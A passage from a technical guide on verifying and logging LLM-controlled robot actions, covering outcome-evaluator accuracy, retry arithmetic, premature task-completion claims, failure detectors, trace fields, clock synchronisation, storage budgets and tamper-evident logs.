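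The evaluator receives only the current observation and the tool's post-condition. Wang and colleagues withhold the planning model's reasoning and its account of what happened, because models are unreliable and biased when evaluating their own work. If the evaluator were also given the planning model's statement that "the cup is now firmly in the gripper", it might mark the action as successful even if the image showed otherwise.

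This restriction has two drawbacks. The evaluator does not receive the user's request, so it can confirm that the robot is holding a cup but not that the person wanted that cup. It also has no earlier image. The cup contract requires every other object to be "upright where it was", and an image taken after the grasp can show that the bottle is upright but not that it has stayed in place. To check such a condition, a builder would also have to supply an image from before the action.

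The verdict gives a status, the evidence for it and, after a failure, a reason. For one failed grasp, the evidence was that the bottle was still on the table and that the gripper had closed without lifting it. The reason was that the robot had stopped too far away. The planning model needs this detail to choose a remedy. It should move the base if the robot was too far away, choose another grasp if the fingers missed, and look again if something blocked the view. The evaluator does not choose the remedy because it lacks the context of the task.

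The evidence of success is sometimes indirect. In one logged run, the robot dropped an empty bottle into a bin. The evaluator accepted the result because the bin was centred in the view, both grippers were empty and no bottle was visible outside the bin. The inference was reasonable, but a bottle that had rolled under the desk would have produced much the same evidence.

### How often the evaluator is right

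Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 90 checkpoints, single moments from recorded runs on three robots. A third were taken after a success, a third during an action and a third after a failure. Two people labelled each checkpoint after watching the complete run. The evaluator, a vision-language model called Qwen3.7-Plus, received only its prompt, which included the post-condition, and the camera images from that moment.

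| True state | Judged correctly | Wrongly judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 100% | n/a |
| Failed | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Still in progress | 86.7% | 13.3% |

The average accuracy was 93.3%, and all six errors were false successes. Wang and colleagues call this the harmful kind of error because it either prevents a retry the robot needed or cuts an action short.

The evaluator checks a VLA repeatedly during one grasp, so the error rate for unfinished actions applies at every check before the grasp is complete. If there were three such checks and the errors were independent, the evaluator would stop the grasp too early in about 35% of cases.

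The sample is also small. Two errors in 30 failed actions are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%, and no errors in 30 successful actions are compatible with a rate of almost 10%.

*FailBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell if a manipulation attempt succeeded. It uses 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. The models were reliable when they could judge success from which object had moved, but they did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two things had made contact. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

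Training a model specifically to detect robot failures did not help. These models scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and the five that could be compared directly with the models they were built from all did worse. Thea's high score is consistent with these results, since its tasks mostly involved moving an object or a drawer a visible distance. For a cup, the harness can add evidence that cameras don't provide. For example, fingers that have closed completely are not holding anything, and a full cup adds measurable load to the wrist.

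### How much checking and retrying helps

The harness raises the overall chance of success by detecting failures and trying again, but it doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this gain. Let `p` be the chance that one attempt succeeds, `α` the chance that the evaluator's verdict is right, and `k` the maximum number of attempts. With `p = 0.8` and `α = 0.93`, each attempt has four possible outcomes.

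| What happened | Verdict | Probability | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744 | Goes on to the next step |
| Success | Failure | 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056 | Repeats an action that had worked |
| Failure | Failure | 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.186 | Tries again |
| Failure | Success | 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 | Goes on without the cup |

The harness tries again after either of the two "failure" verdicts, so the chance of another attempt is r = 0.056 + 0.186 = 0.242. The step ends well on the first attempt with probability 0.744, on the second with probability 0.242 × 0.744, on the third with probability 0.242² × 0.744, and so on. Adding up `k` of these terms gives the chance that the step succeeds:

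```
p* = p × α × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)
where r = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × α
```

With up to five attempts, the probability p\* that a step succeeds is 0.981. A task of five such steps succeeds with probability 0.981⁵, or about 0.91. If the robot tries each step only once and never checks the result, the probability falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

More attempts would add almost nothing, because even an unlimited number would raise the result by less than half a percentage point. What limits the result is the evaluator's accuracy:

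| Evaluator accuracy | Chance of completing five steps |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.28 |
| No checks or retries | 0.33 |

The best accuracy that any model reached on FailBench's assembly tasks was 0.60. At that accuracy, most of the benefit of using an evaluator disappears, and using one that guesses is worse than using none.

The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to be wrong about successes and failures, but Thea's evaluator erred only by accepting failures. If it accepts 6.7% of failures and no successes are misjudged, the five-step figure rises slightly, to about 0.92. If it accepted 22% of failures, the figure would be 0.76.

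### Results on a real robot

Wang and colleagues compared Thea with five other systems on a wheeled robot with two arms. The easiest task was to put one object from a table into a basket, and the next was to do this with every object on the table. The hardest was to drive to one table, fetch a named object and deliver it to another table. Each system had 20 trials on each of the first two tasks and 15 on the third. People judged the outcomes from recordings, independently of Thea's evaluator.

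Three of the five alternatives were learned policies, including π0.5, that controlled the robot from start to finish. Each was trained on 200 demonstrations per task. The other two used the same planning model (GPT-5.5) and the same tools as Thea. One, based on CaP-X, revised its program over several turns. The other was based on SayCan, a 2022 method that picks one skill at a time without judging whether the last one succeeded.

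Thea had the highest success rate on all three tasks. Its lead was small on the easiest task, where 20 trials were too few to clearly distinguish the systems, and grew as the tasks got harder. The formula predicts this pattern because undetected failures accumulate over a longer task. When a learned policy failed partway through a task, the failure went undetected and the run did not recover.

The comparison still doesn't show the effect of the evaluator alone, because Thea also had its scene record and its own way of choosing tools. Wang and colleagues did not test a version with only the evaluator removed.

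### Is the formula a lower bound?

Wang and colleagues call their formula "a lower bound on the true advantage" of a well-designed harness. The formula assumes that the plan is fixed and that every retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. A well-designed harness diagnoses each failure to improve the next attempt, and it can adapt its plan when the scene changes.

The formula's weak point is its assumption about retries, because steps can differ widely even when their average success rate is 0.8. Suppose that one step in ten can never succeed, for example because the cup is stuck to the table, and that the rest succeed 89% of the time. The average is still 0.8, and a robot that never checks still completes five steps with probability 0.33. But retrying cannot help with an impossible step, and the chance that all five steps are possible is only 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With Thea's measured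 error rate for failed actions, the chance of completing the task is about 0.57, compared with the formula's 0.91.

The formula is therefore a lower bound only if an attempt that follows a failure is at least as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A failure may mean that the step is hard, and another attempt may not fix it. Removing the recovery skills from *DynaHarness* lowered task success by less than one percentage point, so those skills rescued few runs. But retries helped Hong and colleagues' pouring robot a lot, because many of its failures were temporary.

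Retries help more when the harness can fix more of the failures. A builder can measure this by recording the success rate separately for first, second and third attempts. If the rate falls sharply from one attempt to the next, the harness should change its approach or ask for help instead of using up its remaining attempts.

The formula also leaves out damage. If a failed grasp knocks over the bottle and a later attempt succeeds, the step still counts as completed, even though it was not done safely.

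### Repeating an action that had worked

The formula counts a mistaken retry only as one used attempt, but on a robot the retry repeats a physical action that had already succeeded. With an accuracy of 0.93 for both kinds of verdict, a mistaken retry would happen at least once in about 30% of five-step tasks.

For some tools, a false failure is worse than a false success, because the robot may repeat an action that already worked. A second call to Hong and colleagues' "pour" tool may overfill the cup. If the robot repeats "pick up" while holding the cup, it may open its fingers for the new grasp and drop it.

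The contract's precondition that the gripper is empty should prevent that drop, but only if the harness checks the fingers themselves rather than Thea's scene record. The record changes only when the evaluator confirms an action, so after a mistaken "failure" it would still show an empty gripper and a cup on the table.

Duplicates also occur when a reply gets lost and the harness sends the command again without checking whether the robot has already acted. Builders can reduce the risk in three ways:

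- **Number the attempts.** If a skill receives the same attempt number twice, it returns the stored result and does not move again.
- **Test the post-condition before a retry.** If the cup is already clear of the table and between the fingers, there is nothing to repeat.
- **Specify end states where possible.** A second request to be at a certain point beside the table does no harm. Thea's `move_base` tool takes a distance instead, so repeating a 0.80-metre move could take the robot 1.60 metres.

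Sometimes the scene doesn't show whether an action succeeded, such as whether the robot added salt to a pot. The harness should then ask a person, because adding salt twice could spoil the meal.

### Declaring a task finished too early

A false completion is a report that the task is done when it isn't. In a simulated test, false completions were common even though the model could usually see its target.

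*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put vision-language models in charge of a simulated humanoid. The model had to find an object such as a sofa, walk to within 20 centimetres of it and stop, and in about half the episodes sit on it. Every half-second, it chose a simple movement, such as walking a short distance, turning or stopping. The simulator kept the body balanced, so that failures would come from the model's choices and not from its control of the legs.

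A verifier checked each proposed movement before the body carried it out, and could substitute a different one. For example, it could reject a "stop" if the target was still out of reach, or a "sit" from the wrong position. Li and colleagues removed the verifier in a test of 100 episodes with the model Gemma-4-31B.

| Measure | With the verifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target | 58% | 51% |
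| Reached it and stopped | 27% | 2% |
| Sat on it | 18.9% | 0% |
| Average steps per episode | 78.5 | 47.5 |

Grid Robotics cites this result as evidence that verification can be decisive. But the verifier judged proposals before they were carried out, whereas Thea's evaluator judges outcomes. The two jobs overlap for "stop", because a request to stop at the target amounts to a claim of having arrived. The shorter episodes suggest that premature stops caused much of the loss, but the experiment cannot show how much, because it also removed the checks on obstacles, stairs and sitting.

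Even with the verifier, the models often misjudged the humanoid's position. Across nine models, in 68% of the episodes in which the model had found the target, the humanoid failed to reach it. In 30% of those failures, the model stopped the humanoid too far away and declared that it had arrived. In another 20%, the humanoid had arrived but the model kept it walking. The models had only camera images and a text history, without joint readings or contact signals. A harness with a distance sensor could settle many of these cases without a vision-language model.

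A distance check can also mark a task complete when it isn't. Grid Robotics cites RegenHarness as a system that distinguishes between what the model proposes, when the controller finishes and what the harness has verified. In one task, a real four-legged robot had to walk an 18.8-metre circuit and return to the start. The robot began 0.23 metres from its goal, and the harness counted anything within 0.40 metres as an arrival, so a check on distance alone would have reported success before the robot moved.

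Because the robot had to end where it started, its final position could not show that it had made the trip, so the harness also required evidence that it had left. The robot went as far as 6.2 metres from the start, and the harness accepted the arrival when the robot was back within 0.25 metres of it. The cup task has the same problem if the person asks the robot to take the cup to the kitchen, wash it and put it back, because a photograph of the cup in the right place would not prove that the robot had moved or washed it.

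In another run, a person asked the robot by voice to inspect a storage area. It walked there, took eight photographs, sent a report and walked back. Reaching the storage area was only part of the request, so the run needed separate evidence for the photographs, the report and the return. RegenHarness checks the user's original goal again once every step has passed. It also ties each verdict to one attempt, so proof that the robot reached the table cannot count later as proof that it reached the door.

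These runs show that the mechanism can work, but they do not measure the rate of false completions. The developers describe a controlled test with outdated positions, premature success signals and repeated requests, but report no results from it. The comparison of similar harnesses in *RegHarness* also lists no matched test of what RegenHarness's parts contribute.

To avoid relying on outdated evidence, Wen and Wang's D-World returns success only after a separate sensing agent has confirmed it from an observation made after the last motion.

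### Errors that the actor and the evaluator share

A second evaluator helps only if its errors can have different causes from the first's. If two evaluators each accept 6.7% of failed grasps and their errors are independent, both will accept the same failure in only 0.4% of failed grasps. But if both make their errors when the robot's hand blocks the camera, they will accept the same 6.7%.

The actor and the evaluator can share several things that cause errors:

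| What they share | How both can be wrong about the cup | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A camera | The hand hides the gap between the fingers and the cup | Finger position, wrist load or another camera |
| A model | Both mistake a red bowl for the cup | A different model, or a measurement of the object's shape |
| A position estimate | The robot is in the wrong place, and its distance to the goal looks right | A marker in the room or an external sensor |
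| An interpretation | Both treat the left cup as the one the person meant | A question to the person |

Thea avoids some of these problems by using different models as planner and evaluator, and the evaluator does not read the planner's reasoning. Both still depend on the same robot's cameras. In the RegenHarness circuit, the arrival distances came from the robot's own position estimate, so an error in that estimate could have made both the navigation and the check wrong.

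Shared errors also make retries less useful. If an awkward viewing angle makes the evaluator count a missed grasp as a success, it will probably do the same for the next miss from that angle. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, so it cannot account for this.

A different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than a second model looking at the same picture. For "pick up", the harness could require both that a model judges the action successful from the camera image and that the finger position matches the width of the cup. Requiring both makes false successes rarer but false failures more common, so it suits tools for which a retry does little harm. Retrying "pour" could do more harm, so the harness should look again when the two checks disagree.

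### Detecting failure from inside the policy

An outcome evaluator usually finds a problem after it has happened. Researchers are also trying to predict failures from signals inside a VLA while the robot is moving. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that combines two such signals.

The first is how unfamiliar the situation is to the policy. The detector reads the numbers in the last layer of the network and measures how far they lie from the numbers produced by the data used to fine-tune the policy. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the data normally vary in that direction. If `f` is the current list of numbers, `m` the average over the data and `C` their covariance matrix, the distance is:

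```
d = √( (f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m) )
```

A difference of 2 is large if that quantity normally varies by 0.5, and small if it varies by 10.

The second signal is whether the policy's new commands agree with its earlier ones. Suppose a VLA outputs a chunk of ten commands, the robot carries out five, and the VLA then computes ten more. The last five commands of the old chunk and the first five of the new one cover the same moments. If they disagree strongly, for example because one chunk would take the robot past a bottle on the left and the other on the right, the policy may be about to fail. The distance signal can catch failures in which the commands remain consistent.

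The detector raises an alarm based on thresholds for the two signals. It needs no examples of failure and no second model, so it adds very little computing time.

Other detectors learn from past failures. According to *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), SAFE trains a small model on a VLA's internal features. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past runs, to balance accuracy against early warning. A detector that waits longer has more evidence, but the robot has less time to react. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method that also predicts the type of failure, which would help the harness choose a remedy.

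A failure detector can be trained on examples of failures, but *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that collecting enough of them can be expensive and possibly unsafe, and that they may not cover the failures a robot meets later.

*ActProbe* (2026) uses only the commands that the policy outputs, and raises two further objections to reading internal features. These features mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a detector that relies on them transfers poorly to new tasks. A builder also cannot read them if the VLA is a closed model.

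These detectors can stop a bad grasp before the fingers close, but they cannot replace the outcome evaluator. A low risk score means the policy is behaving as it usually does, which doesn't establish that the cup is in the gripper. The detector also gets its information from the policy it is checking. If the VLA reaches smoothly for the wrong red cup in a familiar kitchen, its features will look normal and its action chunks will agree, so the detector will have no basis for an alarm.

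## What to record during a run

An outcome evaluator's verdict is of little use later unless the harness stores it with the images and sensor readings it was based on. The trace should show someone who did not see the run what the robot sensed, what the model output, the result of each check and the reason for it, which commands reached the motors, and what happened.

### The fields of a trace

Liang and colleagues list the minimum fields of their Trace Card. The table below sorts them by question.

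| Question | Trace Card fields | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot sense? | Synchronised observations, data-quality flags | Camera images, joint positions, a note that one image arrived late |
| What did the model ask for? | Request, its format and reference frame, candidate interventions | `pick_up(object="cup_2")`, with moving the bottle as an alternative |
| What did each check decide, and why? | Predictions, verifier outputs | Refused, because the path passes 1 cm from the bottle |
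| Which commands reached the motors? | Chosen tools, adapters, controller states | The "pick up" skill, its VLA, and the commanded and measured joint motion |
| What happened? | Outcomes, corrections | The cup is in the gripper, and the person says it is the wrong one |

The card defines its fields but not a file format, so a robot can keep its existing logs. A companion record, the Task Card, states the goal, the permitted tools, the safety constraints and the criteria for success. Without the Task Card, a reader could see that the arm touched the bottle but not whether it was allowed to.

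Data-quality flags can change how readers interpret a whole test. In one round of *DynaHarness* tests, 88 of 800 episodes ended because a connection failed. The success rate was 67.6% with those episodes counted as failures and 76.0% with them excluded. A reader can calculate both rates only if the record marks which episodes lost their connection.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar record for software agents. Its human approval field gives the approver's identity, the question on the screen and the time of the answer. A robot that asks before moving someone's glass bottle needs this field too. The record omits the model's written reasoning because it varies between model versions and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider's contract may forbid logging it. A robot's developers may still want the reasoning for debugging, but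 they should treat it as the model's own account of the decision.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for the safety check on one action returned 79 matches, only one correct. A search on the proper field returned only the correct match.

### What a replay needs

An engineer may want to run a recorded moment again, perhaps with a stricter rule. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, points out that an agent's model, prompts, tools and software environment all change independently, so the record has to fix all of them at the time of the run. The minimum fields of the Trace Card do not include most of these versions. For the cup robot, the harness should store:

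- the exact version of the planning model and the VLA. If a provider can change a model without notice, the date matters as well;
- the full prompt as sent, including the scene description and the tool descriptions, which in Thea change as the system adds lessons from past runs;
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words;
- the calibration of the cameras and the arm;
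- the versions of the software, contracts and rules, including the safety filter's margin and its α.

The harness should store the model's output as well as its settings, because the same settings do not guarantee the same answer. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software monitoring data, defines a field for the random seed but notes only that an identical seed makes an identical result more likely.

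NovaFabric can replay a software agent's run from stored model outputs. In ten test scenarios it made no new model calls, but only two of the ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because it did not also replay the tools' stored replies. This problem is harder for a robot, since the result of "pick up" comes from the physical world.

The recorded images are valid only until the new version would have acted differently. If a stricter rule stops the arm at second 28, the images from second 29 show a motion that would not have happened. The engineer needs a simulator from that point on. After every stretch of motion, Wen and Wang store what D-World needs for this: the starting state of the robot and its digital twin, the commands, and the measured response. They used this record to replay the failed bread grasp with a thinner slice.

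### A trace of the cup task

The trace below is illustrative. The bottle starts in front of the cup, and times are in seconds from the start of the run.

| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | Harness | Request: "Bring me the red cup." Versions and calibration stored as set 31 |
| 2 | 6.905 | Planning model | Attempt 1: `pick_up(object="cup_2")` |
| 3 | 6.931 | Admission check | Attempt 1 refused, `path_blocked`: path passes 0.01 m from `bottle_1`, limit 0.05 m |
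| 4 | 12.480 | Planning model | Attempt 2: `move_aside(object="bottle_1")` |
| 5 | 12.512 | Admission check | Attempt 2 allowed |
| 6 | 21.300 | Outcome evaluator | Attempt 2 succeeded: bottle upright, 0.20 m from its old position |
| 7 | 26.870 | Planning model | Attempt 3: `pick_up(object="cup_2")` |
| 8 | 26.903 | Admission check | Attempt 3 allowed: path clearance 0.09 m |
| 9 | 28.150 | Safety filter | Attempt 3: VLA requested 0.40 m/s towards `bottle_1` at 0.20 m; filter sent 0.30 m/s |
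| 10 | 33.640 | Skill | Attempt 3 ended: joints at rest for 0.2 s |
| 11 | 34.700 | Outcome evaluator | Attempt 3 succeeded: cup between the fingers and clear of the table for 1 s |

Each entry should also point to its evidence, such as the image the admission check used. Attempts 1 and 3 are the same call, so the attempt number connects entry 9 to the right one.

Entry 9 contains both the requested and the corrected speed. If the harness kept only the corrected speed, a reader could not tell whether the VLA had requested a safe speed or the filter had reduced an unsafe one. The filter runs many times a second, so the full series of both speeds belongs in a separate data stream, and the trace needs an entry only when a correction begins or ends.

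### Why the harness must keep refused calls

Without entry 3, the trace would show a robot that was asked for a cup and moved a bottle for no apparent reason. *DynaHarness* keeps an append-only evidence store for each episode, so the program can add entries but not change old ones. The store contains every observation, decision and outcome, including refusals, with the reason for each decision. In the run where the supervisor replaced a push with a pick-and-place, the stored reason shows that the push never ran.

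The harness should store the call exactly as the model wrote it, before any correction. Dos Reis and Dravid note that a log of rejected requests then records what the model output, whatever explanation the model gives later.

A refusal has no physical outcome, so the trace can't show directly whether it was a false veto. The entry should therefore include the measurements behind the decision, such as the 0.01 m clearance and the bottle's estimated position, for an engineer to compare with the images later.

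The record should include the result of the whole task as well as the results of single calls, because an engineer who sees only the call results might remove a useful skill. One DynaHarness skill for turning knobs completed only 21% of its calls, yet success on the task it was built for rose from 0% to 95%.

### Clocks

The entries in a trace come from several computers whose clocks drift apart. Suppose a camera detects a hand near the robot arm, the harness orders a stop 30 ms later, and the arm starts to brake 10 ms after that. The table shows the recorded times if only the camera's clock is wrong.

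| Event | True time | Camera clock 50 ms fast | Camera clock 50 ms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects the hand | 10.000 s | 10.050 s | 9.950 s |
| Harness orders a stop | 10.030 s | 10.030 s | 10.030 s |
| Arm begins to brake | 10.040 s | 10.040 s | 10.040 s |
| Apparent delay from hand to stop order | 30 ms | −20 ms | 80 ms |

With the fast clock, the robot appears to have stopped before the hand arrived, so a correct stop looks like a false alarm. The slow clock makes the harness's reaction look almost three times slower than it was.

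Computers can synchronise their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP) or the more precise Precision Time Protocol (PTP). Some error always remains, so the harness should log the measured offset of each clock. An engineer can also tap the arm in view of a camera and compare the time of the tap in the video with the time of the jolt in the joint readings, although at 30 frames per second this is accurate only to within about 33 ms.

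When two events are closer together than the clock error, timestamps cannot show which came first. Bindschaedler and colleagues number all events with a single counter and mark those that ran at the same time, because a recorder may receive events out of causal order. Attempt numbers also help, since a refusal of attempt 1 must have come after the request for attempt 1.

Each message is also associated with several times. For an image, these are when the camera captured it, when the camera's program published it and when the recorder received it. The capture time matters most for judging a decision, because it shows how old the robot's view of the scene was.

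### Robot logs and software-agent logs

The standard recorder for ROS 2 is rosbag2, which saves timestamped messages in files called "bags". It writes them in the MCAP format by default, according to ROS 2's *Rosbag2* documentation. The earlier default was the database format SQLite3, usually in a fast mode that risked corrupting the file if recording was interrupted, according to Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format*. Foxglove has an interest in the comparison because it develops MCAP, but the problem is relevant to robots, which can lose power in a crash.

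An MCAP file can hold messages of any type. For each message, it stores the publication time, the recording time and an optional sequence number that reveals gaps. It can also hold calibration files and metadata such as the serial numbers of parts. It has no standard field for the time an image was captured, so the image message has to include it. rosbag2 replays messages in the order the recorder received them, unless the user chooses to order them by send time. By default, an image delayed by the network therefore also appears late in the replay.

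Bags can lack the requests that matter most to a harness. Many robot programs call each other through ROS 2 "services", in which one program sends a request and another replies. *Rosbag 2 Updates* (Orlov and Fujita, 2024) explains that rosbag2 can record these requests and replies, but only if an engineer has turned on monitoring for the service. If "pick up" is a service with monitoring off, the bag will contain the arm's motion but not the call that started it.

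Software agents usually produce a different kind of log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still under development, define each call to a model as a "span", an operation with a start, an end and a set of named properties.

| | Robot log | Software-agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A timestamped message in a stream | A span, which can contain other spans |
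| Typical rate | Tens to thousands of messages a second | One span every few seconds |
| Main content | Images, joint readings, motor commands | Prompts, model settings, tool calls |
| Missing for a harness | Why a command went out | What the robot's body and the scene did |

A harness needs both kinds of information. The simplest way to combine them is to publish the harness's events, such as the eleven entries above, as another stream in the bag. If the team keeps two logs, both must contain the same run and attempt numbers and use synchronised clocks.

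### How much to store

Cameras produce nearly all the data. One uncompressed 640×480 colour image takes 0.92 MB, at 3 bytes per pixel. The figures below are for three cameras at 30 frames per second and an arm whose seven joints each report three 8-byte values (such as position, speed and torque) a thousand times a second.

| Data | Calculation | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 3 × 30 × 0.92 MB per second | 299 GB |
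| Compressed video | 3 × 4 Mbit per second | 5.4 GB |
| Joint data | 7 × 3 × 8 bytes × 1,000 per second | 0.6 GB |

A 1 TB disk would fill in 3.3 hours with raw video and joint data, but would last 167 hours with compressed video. The joint data take so little space that there is rarely a reason to record less of them.

Compressing the video to 4 Mbit/s makes it about 55 times smaller but loses detail. A person can still see what happened, but a model may respond differently to the compressed images in a replay. The harness can keep exact copies of only the images it sent to the models. These copies take 1.7 GB an hour for a planning model that receives three images every six seconds, and 20 GB an hour for a VLA that computes a new chunk every half-second.

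Some robots record continuously but hold only the most recent messages in memory, saving them when something goes wrong. ROS Index's *rosbag_snapshot*, which describes a tool for the first version of ROS, compares this to a dash cam. In rosbag2, it is called snapshot mode. selfpatch's *Configuring Snapshot Capture* describes a fault manager that can save both the values of chosen data at the moment of the fault and a rosbag file.

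A summary, which consists of the trace and a few still images, takes the least storage. The table compares the options for one hour, assuming ten saved events of 30 seconds each and, for the summary, 1,000 entries of 512 bytes and 200 images of 100 kB.

| Strategy | Stored in one hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, raw | 299 GB | Fills a disk within hours |
| Everything, compressed | 6.0 GB | Inexact model inputs |
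| Event-triggered, compressed | 0.5 GB | Nothing from events that no one detected |
| Summary | 0.02 GB | No record of the motion between entries |

Event-triggered recording depends on the harness detecting the problem in time. Thea's evaluator classified 2 of 30 failed actions as successes, and neither would have triggered a recording. The robot may also deliver the wrong cup, with no error detected until the person complains a minute later. By then, a 30-second buffer has overwritten the data from the grasp.

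The buffer must also be long enough to include the mistake that caused the failure. Failed episodes in *DynaHarness* went on for almost nine seconds after their last progress, and for 11 seconds when the planner was at fault. A ten-second buffer saved at the end of such a run could miss the mistake. ROS 2's snapshot mode keeps its buffer in memory, so a power failure would erase it. A snapshot can also lack messages that a program sends only once, such as the cameras' positions on the robot, unless the engineer sets the recorder to repeat them in every file.

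The cup robot could reasonably record the trace, joint data and compressed video continuously, and delete the video after a day or two unless an event marks it for keeping. Eight hours of operation take up 48 GB. A separate buffer can hold exact model inputs and save them when a check fails or a person presses a "report" button.

### Recording without delaying control

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds. At every hundredth event, the recorder also sealed a batch of entries, which took about 4 ms, or 30 ms if it also prepared a signed transaction for a blockchain. These delays would not affect a planning model that takes seconds to respond, but a 30 ms delay would make a controller that runs 1,000 times a second miss 30 cycles. The KNOWS filter uses 49.3 ms of each 50 ms step, which leaves 0.7 ms, enough for the median delay but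 not the 4 ms one.

The control loop should therefore copy each entry into reserved memory and continue immediately, while a separate program compresses, seals and writes the data. That program still competes for the processor, network and disk. According to ROS 2's documentation, a heavily loaded processor, slow network or slow storage can cause lost messages at high recording rates. A harness may be busiest just when something is going wrong, so it should drop video frames before records of decisions, and count whatever it drops. By default, rosbag2 can report its losses up to once a second.

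With tool calls, the harness can follow a stricter rule and wait until the entry for an admitted call is on disk before dispatching the call, so that a crash during the motion still leaves a record of what the robot was attempting. If the recorder has failed, the harness can refuse new calls, but it must never delay a stop to wait for the recorder.

### Making changes detectable

After an accident, the company that operates the robot may have a reason to alter the record. MCAP's checksums do not prevent this, because they detect accidental damage and anyone who edits the file can compute new ones. Most tamper-evident logs start with a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short digest, and even a small change to the data produces a different digest. Each entry's digest also covers the one before it:

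```
digest(n) = hash( digest(n − 1) + entry(n) )
```

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 3 of the cup trace, digest 3 and every later digest change. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, uses this kind of chain to record every decision to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval. Each entry includes a digest of the evidence, such as the mission version and the reason code.

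If the log is protected only by a chain, someone who controls the robot's computer can delete the whole log or compute a new, consistent chain. The harness therefore has to sign the latest digest regularly with a secret key or send it to a separate service. The signature helps only if the person altering the log cannot use the key. Keeping a full copy of the log off the robot also protects against loss, since a digest cannot restore missing entries.

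Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later digest to check that entry against. Sealing the entries in batches made those changes detectable. A forged but internally consistent second version of the log was detected only by comparing it with digests published elsewhere.

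The interval between published digests determines how much recent history someone can rewrite. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, the interval is 100 seconds, almost three times as long as the cup task. A robot should publish a digest at the end of each task and immediately after any protective stop. *AuthGuard-R* suggests publishing one after every privileged action in high-risk settings.

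Where to publish the record depends on who has to trust it. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and recommend the blockchain mainly for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator controls an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

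None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the camera calibration is off by 4 cm, entry 8 will give a clearance of 0.09 m when the real one is 0.05 m, and the chain will preserve the error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The log may also be missing commands that bypassed the harness.

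The best protection against false and missing entries is a second, independent record, such as the motor drives' log of the commands they received or the safety controller's log of its stops.

### People in the recordings

A robot in a home records everyone who comes into view, including guests and children. The owner can agree to this, but guests may not know about it. Audio and prompts can be just as sensitive, so an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires tools that can capture prompts to let users turn that capture off.

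The most reliable protection is not to store the data. The cup robot could crop its stored images to the table and the arm, keep speech only from the moment someone addresses it, and record a passer-by's position without a picture. Blurring faces before storage also helps, but the software must leave hands visible, because a hand near the gripper may be the most important evidence in the recording. For data that is stored, *AuthGuard-R* recommends encryption, access based on a person's role, and keeping only the evidence an investigation needs. The law may require some of this data to be kept for a minimum period.

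Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues make erasure possible by chaining only a short record of each event, which includes a digest of the full content. They encrypt the content and store it separately, with a different key for each event, so an auditor can receive keys for only the events they need. All the keys in a batch come from one batch key. To erase content, the operator destroys the key material for its batch, which leaves the chain valid. Erasing a single event therefore means encrypting the others in the batch again, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. Whether this kind of erasure satisfies data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what someone could learn from the remaining data.

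Even with every image removed, the trace still contains tool names and times in readable form. A series of "pick up" and "navigate to" calls can show when people in the house are awake and when they are away, so the operator should restrict access to the trace as well as to the video.

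## Using the records for audits and investigations

After an accident, an investigator works backwards through the trace from the harm to its cause. The last error before the harm is usually the easiest to see, but it may only be the result of an earlier one. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory tasks for robots, has a useful rule for failed runs. It takes the cause to be the first decisive error, which is the earliest error that the robot did not correct and after which the run could no longer succeed. For an accident, the investigator looks for the earliest uncorrected error that led to the harm:

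1. Fix the time of harm, using sensors that do not depend on the model.
2. Walk back from that time through the motor command, the safety filter, the admission check, the model's request and the observations behind it.
3. At each entry, check whether the component responded correctly to its inputs, and whether those inputs were true.
4. Find the earliest entry that conflicts with independent evidence.
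5. Test the explanation by replaying the run with only that entry or component changed.

### Two explanations for a broken bottle

Suppose the cup robot has moved the glass bottle aside. The admission check calculates that the path to the cup now passes 0.09 m from the bottle, and allows the grasp. On the way to the cup, the gripper knocks the bottle off the table.

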